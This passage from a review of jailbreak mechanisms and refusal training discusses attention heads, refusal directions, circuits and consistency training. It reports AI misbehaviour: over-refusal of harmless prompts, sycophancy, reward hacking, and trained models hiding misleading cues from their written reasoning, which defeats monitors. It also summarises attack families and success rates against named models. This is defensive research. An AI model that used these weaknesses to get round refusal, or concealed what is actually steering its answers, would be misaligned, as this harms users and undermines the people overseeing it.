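Two unrelated wrappers would therefore get a similarity of 0.5 because both calculations subtract the same plain requests. The transfer has a similar explanation. Subtracting the first vector from the state b gives b − a + c, which contains all of c, the state in which the model refuses. Real averages won't be exactly at right angles, so this example doesn't reproduce the experiment, but it shows how little the wrappers need to share to produce these results.

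The experiment shows that pushing a model back towards its state for a plain request can restore refusal in many wrappers. That is useful for designing defences, and it suggests that the wrappers leave a later stage of refusal intact. The experiment doesn't show that they all prevent refusal in the same way. A correction computed from successful and failed prompts in the same wrapper would be a better test, because it wouldn't depend on the plain requests. The researchers would also need to check whether the correction makes the model refuse harmless requests.

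Ball and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism in the harm signal at the end of the prompt. Most successful jailbreaks lowered this signal, but those that lowered it more weren't necessarily more effective. Requests embedded in a set of poems lowered it about as much as any jailbreak they tried, yet succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. An evil persona lowered it much less and succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen. If every jailbreak worked by hiding the harm, the poems should have succeeded more often than the persona.

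### Two attention heads under seven jailbreaks

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, which appeared in 2026 as *JailbreakScope*, compared jailbreaks at the level of individual attention heads. They gave each head a refusal score,

score = o · u(refusal word) − o · u(affirmative word),

where o is the head's output and each u is the vector that the model uses to turn its final state into the probability of a particular word. For Llama 2 7B, the words were "Sorry" and "Sure". The head that contributed most to refusing harmful requests became the refusal head, and the one that contributed most to accepting harmless requests became the affirmation head.

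They then measured both heads on jailbreaks that had succeeded, scaling each head so that its normal level of activity was 1. These are the results for two of their five models:

| Prompt | Llama 2 7B: affirmation | Llama 2 7B: refusal | Llama 3 8B: affirmation | Llama 3 8B: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | −0.34 | 1.00 |
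| Optimized string | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Rewriting by another model | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Rewriting inside a set task | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Nested fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Code | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Template from a genetic algorithm | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Template mutated from human ones | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

He et al. conclude that all seven methods suppress refusal and strengthen affirmation to different degrees, but their numbers better fit a division of the methods into families. In Llama 2 7B, optimized strings and rewriting by another model switch on the affirmation head and leave the refusal head at full strength. The templates weaken the refusal head and hardly affect the affirmation head. Fiction, code and set tasks change both. Llama 3 8B shows nearly the same grouping, although its heads and training are different.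 The grouping does not hold in Vicuna 7B, where code and set tasks leave the refusal head at full strength, so it may depend on training.

Timing could explain some of these differences. In some successful jailbreaks, the model begins with a refusal and then helps anyway. Its internal state just before it answers looks like that of an ordinary refusal, and whatever makes it comply acts later. Two jailbreaks could look different in the table because they take effect at different times, even if they act on the same components.

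The method also favours heads near the end of the network. It counts only what a head contributes directly to the choice of word, so an early head that works by influencing later ones scores close to zero. Separate pathways would also be most likely to have merged by the late layers. Finding the same two heads involved in every jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of a shared pathway. The finding that jailbreaks affect those heads differently is better evidence that something earlier in the network differs.

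### Rewritten requests

A case study of Llama 3 8B suggests a similar division between templates and rewriting. *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a visual tool for tracing jailbreaks through a model's layers and neurons, where a neuron is a single row of one of the model's weight matrices. A security researcher used the tool to switch off neurons that help the model resist one template attack. The model's resistance to two other template attacks fell much more than its resistance to a method that rewrites the request. The harm signal also developed similarly across the layers for all three template attacks, but differently for the rewritten requests. The researcher concluded that templates exploit a shared failure pathway and that rewritten requests get past refusal through a different one.

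He and colleagues' figures for the same model support this. Both template methods left the affirmation head almost inactive, at 0.08 and 0.11, while rewriting by another model raised its activation to 0.78. The two studies used different techniques, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Their results also fit Chua and colleagues' finding that rewriting lowers the harm signal but personas don't. However, the *NeuroBreak* result comes from one person's session with one rewriting method, and it lacks a useful control, which would be to switch off an equal number of random neurons.

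In another session with the tool, a second researcher switched off neurons in the last layer that seemed to push the model towards harm, and the model's internal states moved towards the safe side. But when the researcher switched off such neurons in every layer, the model became less safe. Some of these neurons had strong links to later ones, and Chuhan Zhang and colleagues suggest that they help sustain refusal through those links. A neuron's apparent role can therefore be misleading, and a description of a circuit needs to include how its neurons affect one another as well as which ones seem "harmful" or "safe".

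### Predictions that fail on new methods

The main evidence for separate pathways comes from probes. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests, which they count as 10,800 attempts in all. They trained probes to predict from the model's state at the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that could pick up more complicated patterns. The researchers then left one method out of training at a time and tested the probes on it:

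| Model | Accuracy, known methods | Mean accuracy, held-out methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70% or more | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over 80% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Over 80% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | Over 80% | 74–79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% or more | 41–51% |

The ranges cover the three types of probe. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt, though they add that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

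Much of the drop has a simpler explanation. Success rates varied widely between methods. On Ministral, the typical method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one over 90%. A probe could therefore do well on known methods by identifying the wrapper and using its average success rate. That would not help with a wrapper absent from the probe's training data, even if all the wrappers acted through one pathway.

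Accuracy is also a poor measure here. Each held-out method supplied about 300 attempts, one for each request, so successes and failures couldn't be balanced as they were in training. No method succeeded more than 14% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B, so always predicting failure would have been right at least 86% of the time, well above the probes' 55–64%. Suppose a new method succeeds on 30 of 300 requests, and a probe scores all 30 higher than the other 270. If the method's unfamiliarity also pushes every score above the cutoff, the probe predicts 300 successes and its accuracy is 10%, despite a perfect ranking. Reporting how well the probes ranked the attempts would show whether this happened.

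Another of Kirch and colleagues' results suggests that different presentations share circuits. They used their best type of probe to shift the models' internal states away from those it associated with successful jailbreaks. The five models' average compliance rate on 100 plain harmful requests from a different source fell from 21.0% to 4.8%, even though the probe had been trained on prompts written with dozens of jailbreak methods. As with Ball and colleagues' vectors, the adjustment could be acting on a stage that all refusals share.

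The two studies are compatible if jailbreaks interfere with refusal at different points and a later stage still works. A correction at that stage would then transfer between jailbreaks, while a signal that predicts whether one jailbreak succeeds might be irrelevant to another. Nobody has tested this by applying both studies' methods to the same prompts and models. Ball and colleagues used mostly older models than Kirch and colleagues did, and chose only jailbreaks that worked well.

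### Several directions that control refusal

A shared pathway seemed more likely when refusal appeared to depend on a single direction, because every jailbreak would have to affect that direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) weakened this argument. Arditi and colleagues had computed their direction by subtracting averages, while Wollschläger and colleagues used optimization to search for directions that control refusal and have little effect on answers to harmless requests.

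They found whole regions of such directions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Each region is a cone, made up of all the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0,

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. In a cone with two dimensions, b₁ and b₂ each control refusal, and so does every direction between them. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though control became less reliable as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

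A cone doesn't by itself show that there are several mechanisms, because directions at right angles can still affect each other. Suppose a model's state is (5, 2), and a later layer adds half of the first number to the second, making it 4.5. If a researcher sets the first number to zero before that layer, the second ends up at 2 instead of 4.5, even though the researcher didn't change it directly. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models, where removing one refusal direction weakened another at right angles to it in later layers.

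They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions, u and v, are representationally independent if, in every layer they check,

cos(x, u) = cos(x without v, u) and cos(x, v) = cos(x without u, v),

where x is the model's state and "x without v" is its state in a run with v removed throughout. They added this condition to their search and still found several directions that influenced refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as they intervened on more of these directions together. Combining directions that they had computed from averages in different layers gave no such improvement. This suggests that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal and aren't just several views of one signal.

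Wollschläger and colleagues didn't link any direction to a particular kind of prompt. Their only test from the input side used strings optimized to suppress one of the independent directions. The strings did suppress it, and 36% of the prompts succeeded. This shows that a prompt can suppress the direction, but not that a role-play or a translation ever does. The search also used the same target answers for every direction, which the researchers note may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

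A natural next step would be to measure the independent directions on ordinary presentations. Role-play might weaken one direction and translation another. If restoring each direction then brought back refusals only for the presentation that had weakened it, this would be much stronger evidence for separate pathways than failed probes. If every presentation weakened all the directions together, the model might have several refusal mechanisms that fail for a common reason.

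### No single essential component

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a July 2026 study, looked for a single component that refusal depends on and found none. Such a component would have let researchers check whether each presentation of a harmful request disrupts it. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the study tested all 336 attention heads one at a time, and none of the tests changed the model's refusal of harmful requests. Removing a whole layer of attention heads didn't stop refusal either. Larger interventions stopped it only by turning the model's output into gibberish, even for harmless requests. The search for a single component gave a similar result in a 14-billion-weight Phi-3 model with heavier safety training.

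Refusal in these models therefore seems to be spread across many components, with enough redundancy to survive the loss of any one. The study didn't test individual feed-forward neurons or sparse features (combinations of neurons that researchers extract with a separate network), so a compact mechanism could still exist among them. The result also doesn't rule out a small group of heads that matter together but not individually. Yin and colleagues found that eight heads together could have a large effect on refusal in Llama 3 8B.

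Redundancy makes it harder to compare presentations. If a researcher restores one head during a role-play and the model still complies, the head may be unrelated to the failure, or the role-play may have disrupted several heads that all need restoring. Chowdhury and colleagues ran into a similar problem when their three scenario heads reproduced only part of the scenario's effect. Experiments have to intervene on groups of components, and there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

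### Searching for a circuit automatically

Circuit-discovery methods search for such groups automatically. They treat the model as a network of connections, or edges, between attention heads and feed-forward layers, and look for a small set of edges that reproduces a behaviour. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) applied two of these methods to Llama 2 7B, which has about 1.6 million edges by their count. They used 100 jailbreak prompts for the search and 50 for testing, all containing optimized strings.

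One method estimates how much the model's error would change if an edge carried nothing:

change in error ≈ (0 − e) · ∂L/∂e,

where e is the signal on the edge and L measures how badly the model predicts the compliant answer. The estimate is cheap because it covers every edge at once, but it treats edges separately and assumes that their effects are roughly linear. The other method learns which edges to keep by training on all of them together. With fewer than 10% of the edges, the first method couldn't reproduce the jailbreak behaviour, while the second could. That is what we would expect if the behaviour depends on how edges work together.

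Mehrbod and colleagues then removed a circuit containing 5% of the edges while the model chose the first token of its answer, and let the intact model write the rest. As a control, they started the answer with a random token. These are the refusal rates:

| First token chosen by | Hacking and theft requests | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28% | 30% |
| Model without the circuit (found using 1 answer token) | 36% | 54% |
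| Model without the circuit (found using 3 answer tokens) | 48% | 80% |

The study's main result is the 80% figure, but a random token already produced refusals 30% of the time. The circuit accounts for the remaining 50 points in that column and for 20 points in the other column. Some of that effect may come from general damage to the model. Without the circuit, it wrote nonsense when it had to produce a whole answer, and its first tokens were often repetitive and almost always the same. Mehrbod and colleagues didn't check whether removing the circuit harmed other tasks.

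It is also unclear what the circuit does. The researchers searched for edges that help the model begin with an agreeable phrase, and these strings are usually optimized to make such a phrase more likely. The circuit may therefore be the one Llama 2 uses to begin any helpful answer. Running the same search on harmless requests would test this. If it found mostly the same edges, the circuit would be part of ordinary compliance, and finding it active in every successful jailbreak would be unsurprising.

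### What counts as a circuit

In the strict sense, a circuit should reproduce the behaviour by itself, the behaviour should disappear without it, and the rest of the model should still work. Mehrbod and colleagues' edges meet the first condition for the opening of an answer to one kind of attack, and partly meet the second. He and colleagues measured the activity of two heads but did not test whether they are sufficient. Ball and colleagues' vectors and Wollschläger and colleagues' directions pass intervention tests, but they describe the states that circuits read from and write to. None of these studies has identified a complete circuit for even one presentation, so none can show whether two presentations use the same circuit.

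To compare circuits directly, researchers would run the same search separately on two presentations, such as role-play and translation, and count the edges the two circuits share. In Llama 2 7B, a circuit with 5% of the edges has about 80,000 edges. Two such circuits chosen at random would share about 4,000, so an overlap of 40,000 would be ten times the amount expected by chance. The researchers would also need to run the search twice on different role-play prompts, because two searches for the same circuit won't return identical edges. If two role-play searches shared 45,000 edges, an overlap of 40,000 with translation would suggest nearly the same circuit. They would then test whether the shared edges matter by removing each circuit while the model processes the other presentation.

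Existing results are a poor substitute for this comparison because they come from small open models, mostly with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and from prompts that few ordinary users would write. Optimized strings are convenient because a researcher can generate hundreds of them automatically without changing the request itself. But because these strings are tuned against a model's weights, they may exploit weaknesses that role-play and translation do not.

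Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations are even harder to explain this way. Ball and colleagues suggest that they may work through distinctly different processes, and the transfer of a vector from a prompt with a few examples can't show whether this is true. In a long prompt, some attention heads must carry information from the demonstrations to the request or the answer. A plain request has no demonstrations, so any circuit for many-shot prompts must include parts that a circuit for plain requests lacks. It is unclear whether those parts feed into the same late stage of refusal that the corrections for other jailbreaks seem to reach.

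## Can training make refusal independent of presentation?

Safety training protects models best against the presentations it includes, so an obvious remedy is to include more of them. Developers can add wrapped requests to the refusal data, train a model to respond to a wrapped request as it does to the plain one, or change how the model produces refusals internally. All of these methods can greatly lower attack success rates. There is much less evidence that they protect against kinds of presentation left out of training, and most also make models refuse more harmless requests.

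### Adding wrapped requests to the data

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning with a wrapped harmful request as the prompt and a refusal as the answer. WildJailbreak, released in 2024, is a large public dataset of such prompts, along with harmless ones in similar wording. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data include many of them, but after that training the 7B Instruct model still failed to refuse about a fifth of the harmful adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak's evaluation set.

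Earlier experiments give little reason to expect that training a model to refuse requests presented in one way will transfer widely to others. Andriushchenko and Flammarion taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests, but tested the model on more past-tense requests. Peng and colleagues trained a Llama model on some language games, and it still failed on others.

Both experiments treat a presentation as either familiar or new, although some new prompts are much closer to the training examples than others. Paul Wang's *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (2026) takes this closeness into account. Wang fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on 47 prompts that have many close neighbours in a pool of over 80,000 WildJailbreak examples, then tests the models on 2,999 other prompts at various distances from those 47, measured with each model's own vectors for the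 prompts.

If refusal fell quickly with distance from the training prompts, the models would have learned to refuse only similar prompts. If it stayed level, they might have learned something general about harm, or they might be refusing everything, so the test also needs harmless prompts at each distance. This distance also mixes topic with presentation, so a role-play about burglary might be closer to a plain question about burglary than to a role-play about tax fraud.

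### Matching the answer to the plain request

If a model refuses a plain harmful request, that refusal is also the right answer when the request is wrapped in other text. Consistency training uses the refusal as the training target. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this method on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, and on four open Gemma models. They used both versions against jailbreaks and against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

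The jailbreak data consisted of HarmBench requests wrapped in several ways, including role-play, added text at either end, and long lists of harmless requests. It included only pairs in which the model refused the plain request x and answered the wrapped one, W(x), which are exactly the cases counted in the generalization gap. Each model had between 830 and 1,330 such pairs.

The first version, output matching, samples an answer y from the original model's response to x. It then trains the model to give the same answer to W(x) by minimizing

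−Σ log π(yₜ | W(x), y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

This is the usual SFT loss with a different prompt. Because of the filter, every y is a refusal, so output matching here trains the model to refuse wrapped requests, using refusals it wrote itself. Developers who change their policy on what to refuse can generate new targets instead of rewriting a dataset.

The second version, activation matching, trains the model's internal states on W(x), rather than its answer, to resemble the original model's states on x. The table compares both versions' effects on Gemini 2.5 Flash with those of two other methods that used the same wrapped requests. One trained the model on refusals written by the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other used DPO to train the model to prefer its response to the plain request over its response to the wrapped one. ClearHarm is a set of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks.

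| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuard test set | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Output matching | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation matching | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

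Averaged over the two tests of each kind, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time with output matching, and the model answered 75.5% of harmless prompts. With activation matching, those figures were 38.1% and 88.3%. Output matching protects much better, but a model that refuses a quarter of the harmless prompts in these tests would annoy many people. It would refuse a smaller share of harmless prompts in everyday use, since the tests consist of harmless prompts that look harmful.

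Most of the reduction in attack success doesn't depend on the model writing its own refusals. Training on the older model's refusals cut attack success on ClearHarm to 11.2%, and the resulting model answered more harmless prompts than the output-matched one. On Gemma 3 4B, training on an older model's refusals cut attack success on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for output matching, but this time it led to more over-refusal. The methods may differ mainly in how they balance safety and helpfulness. Irpan and colleagues chose one run per method by a score that combined the two, and some other settings of output matching gave Gemini less protection with less over-refusal.

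The pattern of over-refusal suggests that Gemini learned to react partly to the wrappers. After output matching, the share of harmless prompts it answered fell by 25.0 points on WildJailbreak, where the prompts have adversarial wording, and by 11.6 points on XSTest, where they don't. With DPO, the falls were 34.3 and 5.8 points. The training set contained wrapped harmful requests but no wrapped harmless ones, which could explain the pattern. Irpan and colleagues left harmless examples out to compare the methods in isolation, and expect that adding them would reduce over-refusal. That seems likely. Chua and colleagues' HARC, which trains the harm and refusal signals together, lowered both over-refusal and attack success.

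The results are weaker evidence about held-out presentations, because the test attacks mix kinds from the training set with new kinds and the reported rates combine them. If a tenth of the ClearHarm prompts used new kinds of attack and all the successes came from those, a 2.9% overall rate would mean a 29% rate on new kinds. The attacks also weren't adapted to the trained models, as a determined user's would be.

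### Matching the internal states

Before training any model to match activations, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching them could help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer and replaced its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they replaced activations at only one layer, the rate was 65%.

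Activation matching tries to build this replacement into the weights. It minimizes the average, over layers and tokens, of

‖h(W(x)) − h₀(x)‖²,

where h is the state of the model in training and h₀ is the state of the original model, which stays fixed. Matching every token made training unstable, so the loss covers only the run of tokens that both prompts share at the end. When a wrapper adds text after the request, that run shrinks to the formatting tokens just before the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play weakens the distinction between harmful and harmless requests most at those tokens, so they are a sensible place to intervene.

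The benefit varied widely between models. On ClearHarm, activation matching cut attack success from 71.3% to 13.5% in Gemma 2 27B, without worsening results on either test of harmless prompts. In Gemma 3 27B, it cut attack success only from 76.4% to 56.3%. Irpan and colleagues used the same weight for the activation-matching loss in all the models, and a weight better suited to each model might have narrowed the difference. Combining both losses on Gemini did no better than output matching alone, perhaps because the output loss dominated training.

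Activation matching also seems to preserve more of the model's usual range of responses. Gemini sometimes refuses a role-play outright and sometimes stays in character while withholding the instructions. It took the second approach more often after activation matching than after output matching, and its refusals gave fuller explanations. Users who want fiction may prefer this, and it meets the standard that a model should withhold dangerous information without abandoning the story.

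### The same behaviour without the same states

Training a model to answer a plain and a wrapped request the same way doesn't necessarily make its internal states for the two more alike. In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy experiments with Gemma 3 4B, output matching made the answers more consistent but increased the distance between the model's activations for the two requests. Activation matching reduced that distance but did little to lower the output-matching loss. Both methods made the model less sycophantic.

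Training can therefore make behaviour uniform without making the representation uniform. Suppose the model's state is (3, 1) for a plain request and (1, 2) for the wrapped request, and only the first number controls refusal. The distance between the states is about 2.2. If training moves the wrapped state to (3, 6), the model refuses both requests, although the distance has grown to 5.

However, the measured distance appears to be the activation-matching loss, which compares the trained model's state on the wrapped prompt with the *original* model's state on the plain one. Training can shift all of a model's states, so this distance could rise even if the trained model represents the two prompts more similarly than the original did. Comparing the trained model's own states on both prompts would avoid this problem. The result also comes from a sycophancy experiment on one small model, and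 refusal may behave differently. After HARC training, which acts on internal directions as well as on outputs, the model's representations of wrapped harmful requests did move closer to those of plain ones.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

Output matching shows a model finished refusals, but the model never practises recovering from its own bad answers. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) have the model answer the wrapped request itself. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token of that answer as if it were responding to the plain request. Training minimizes the average of

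log π(yₜ | W(x), y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. Suppose π begins its answer with an agreeable word that has probability 0.9 in the wrapper but 0.01 after the plain request. The difference is log 90, or about 4.5, which is a large penalty. A refusing word with probability 0.1 in the wrapper and 0.9 after the plain request scores −2.2, so training makes that word more likely. As the model improves, it generates new answers and gets new corrections.

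Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests in role-plays and other scenarios, then tested them on 100 different requests. Both on-policy training and ordinary output matching cut the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks from 32–38% to 4% or less. The two methods look equally good on this test alone.

They then trained a separate attacker for each model. The attacker, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, learned by reinforcement learning to write prompts that worked on that particular target. For each of 83 requests it had eight sessions of five tries, and it could read the target's earlier responses. The table shows the share of requests on which any try succeeded, followed by scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems:

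| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: original | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Attack success: output matching | 16.9% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Attack success: on-policy | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Mathematics: original | 89.2% | 80.8% | 90.6% |
| Mathematics: output matching | 87.6% | 57.4% | 6.8% |
| Mathematics: on-policy | 88.6% | 59.2% | 88.4% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the attack figures for output matching on the two Qwen models are about 12% and 4%, which narrows the difference but doesn't reverse it.)

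The perfect score for output matching on GPT-OSS-20B is no evidence of safety, because the trained model could no longer help anyone, including an attacker. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 6.8% on mathematics problems and from 62.6% to 3.5% on difficult science questions. On-policy training largely preserved GPT-OSS-20B's abilities, but the degradation in the other models was too large to call "minimal". Qwen3 8B lost more than 21 points in mathematics and 19 in science, and Qwen3 4B's score on following instructions fell from 84.3% to 68.4%.

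The damage from output matching may partly reflect how Han and colleagues ran it. They used a learning rate ten times higher than for on-policy training and made five to nine passes through the data, whereas Irpan and colleagues made one. In Irpan and colleagues' tests of general knowledge, output matching did better than training on an older model's refusals. A lower learning rate and fewer passes might therefore have kept GPT-OSS-20B working, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from training on the model's own answers.

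Even so, up to 40 adaptive tries on each of 83 requests are a much harder test than a single fixed prompt, and the attacks almost never succeeded against the on-policy models. The scoring slightly favors these models, because a response counts as a successful attack only if it is not a refusal and scores at least 0.75 for how convincing and specific it is. A non-refusal rated 4 out of 5 for convincingness and 3 out of 5 for specificity scores 0.625, so it counts as a failed attack.

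The test presentations also resembled those used in training. All the training wrappers were role-plays or scenarios, and the attacker worked from similar examples. The requests were new, but the experiment did not test translation, code or long runs of demonstrations. Han and colleagues report that output matching caused much more over-refusal than on-policy training in GPT-OSS-20B, but they give no rate. One of their examples of success is a refusal to write a film scene in which a scammer tries to trick a victim. A model should refuse the plain version, which asks for a scam script, but a screenwriter could reasonably want the scene.

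### When the model only hides the influence

The clearest test of consistency training on presentations not used in training concerns sycophancy. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on multiple-choice questions that came with someone's argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on five other kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's stated preference or a series of wrongly answered examples, and reported separate results for each.

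Output matching greatly reduced the influence of the cue used in training. The average influence of the five new cues also fell in Llama, but not in GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because that model became more likely to follow a wrong answer planted in an earlier assistant turn. This was the only cue spread over several turns, as demonstrations of harmful compliance usually are. A single score for all six cues would have hidden this failure, just as a combined score for old and new jailbreaks can hide failures on the new ones.

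Output matching also made both models less likely to mention cues that still influenced them. Imran and colleagues found that, on questions where adding a cue had switched the model to the wrong answer, the output-matched models mentioned the cue much less often than the original models did. This follows from the loss, because the target is a response to a prompt without the cue and so never mentions it. Copying that response can teach a model to reason as if the cue were absent while still choosing the answer the cue suggests.

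For refusal, this would matter most in models that write out their reasoning. OpenAI's o1 sometimes wrote that a past-tense request might be harmful before answering it, which a monitor could detect. A model trained to match outputs might fail in an unfamiliar wrapper without writing any such warning. Nobody has tested this for jailbreaks, and the harm could be small if the model rarely fails.

As an alternative, Imran and colleagues match only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. If p is its rate with the cue and p₀ its rate without, each response receives the reward

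−(p − p₀)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. With rates of 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that resists gets +0.14. The wording of the response has no direct effect on the reward. Rate matching reduced the average influence of new cues in both models and mostly preserved their tendency to mention the cue, though GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the cue from training less often.

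The same reward could apply to harmful help given in response to wrapped requests. It would score a blunt refusal and a refusal in a pirate's voice the same, whereas output matching favours the wording of the plain refusal. The method needed only 64 training questions, but it sampled 128 answers to each version of every question, more than 16,000 in all.

### Consistently bad answers

Consistency training relies on the model handling the plain request well. If the model answers a harmful request in plain form, the training can teach it to answer that request in other forms too. The model in the earlier example refuses 180 of 200 plain requests. In a role-play, it answers 54 of those 180 but refuses 8 of the 20 that it answers in plain form. If training made its role-play responses match its plain ones perfectly, the generalization gap would be zero. The model would refuse the 54 in the role-play,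 but it would also start giving harmful answers to the 8. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by training only on requests that the model refused in plain form.

Africa and Mani (2026) tested the danger directly in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models to have a particular fault, then applied several kinds of consistency training. In models made sycophantic, activation matching raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 18.8 percentage points on average. Output matching raised it by 10.0 points, though this increase was not statistically significant. These models often gave sycophantic answers even to prompts without a user's opinion, so the training targets contained the fault. The same methods reduced sycophancy in Irpan and colleagues' experiments because the models they started from usually gave sound answers to plain prompts.

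In models that had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, activation matching lowered the rate of it by 55.2 points and output matching by 48.5. Both methods also lowered emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, by a little over 17 points. Activation matching raised reliance on misleading patterns in the training data by 9.5 points on average, while output matching lowered it by 13.2. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces faults that stay stable when the prompt changes and suppresses those that don't. In support, they found that two Llama models of different sizes differed about ten times as much in their reward-hacking outputs as in their sycophantic ones. This is suggestive, but the comparison measures agreement between two models, while the explanation concerns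 one model's behaviour across different prompts.

The refusal failures most at risk of becoming entrenched would be those where a model answers a harmful request however it is presented. Comparing presentations would not reveal these failures, because the model already responds consistently, so someone has to judge its answers to plainly worded requests.

Africa and Mani also measured harmful compliance on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score increased from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, and rose in 489 of 494 runs. The training prompts did not target harmful requests, and further fine-tuning of any kind might have weakened refusal, so consistency may not be the cause. The increase is still a good reason to repeat safety tests after consistency training, even when the training's purpose is unrelated to refusal.

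### Correcting unusual concepts

Another approach is to detect when a prompt is unfamiliar to the model. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each residual-stream vector as a combination of a few "concepts" from a dictionary (65,536 entries for Llama 3.1 8B). Unfamiliar text tends to activate more concepts. When the researchers put a typo in every word of a simple story, a small model trained on clean stories activated nearly 30% more concepts.

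They score how unusual a prompt is with

(reconstruction error ÷ s) + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) ÷ pᵢ),

where s is the typical error, zᵢ is how strongly concept i is active, and pᵢ is how often it is active in normal text. A concept that appears in half of normal examples adds nothing to the score. One that appears in 1% of them adds 4.6 for each unit of activation.

Suresh and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks also look unusual by these measures. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to align the internal directions that these prompts disturb, and report that this made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without weakening its general reasoning.

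The approach may work better for some presentations than others, because harmful requests don't always look unfamiliar. A string of random characters is easy to recognize as unfamiliar, but a question about how people did something in the past is ordinary English. Harmless requests can also look unfamiliar, for example when they are full of typos, so a test of over-refusal for this method should include misspelled and oddly formatted harmless requests as well as XSTest's neatly written ones.

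### Building several ways to refuse

The methods so far mostly strengthen the mechanism the model already uses to refuse. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) try to give the model several such mechanisms. In engineering, a fail-closed system denies access when a part breaks. Current models do the opposite, since removing a single direction can stop most refusals.

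Training proceeds in up to ten rounds. In each round, Coalson and Hong search for a direction that controls refusal, using the optimization method of Wollschläger and colleagues. They then remove this direction, and all those from earlier rounds, from the model's states on harmful requests:

h′ = h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far. With those directions missing, they train the model to produce its usual refusals. To succeed, it has to find another way to refuse. A separate term keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

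They tested six kinds of attack on five models. The table gives the average attack success rate and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered:

| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | XSTest answered, before | XSTest answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
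| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

The average attack success rate after training was 1.6%. Coalson and Hong report that the models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, but this figure gives equal weight to XSTest and ordinary instructions, which the models nearly always answer. On XSTest alone, the average share answered fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. Even that may be an overestimate, since the training data included 200 other XSTest prompts and the test had only 50.

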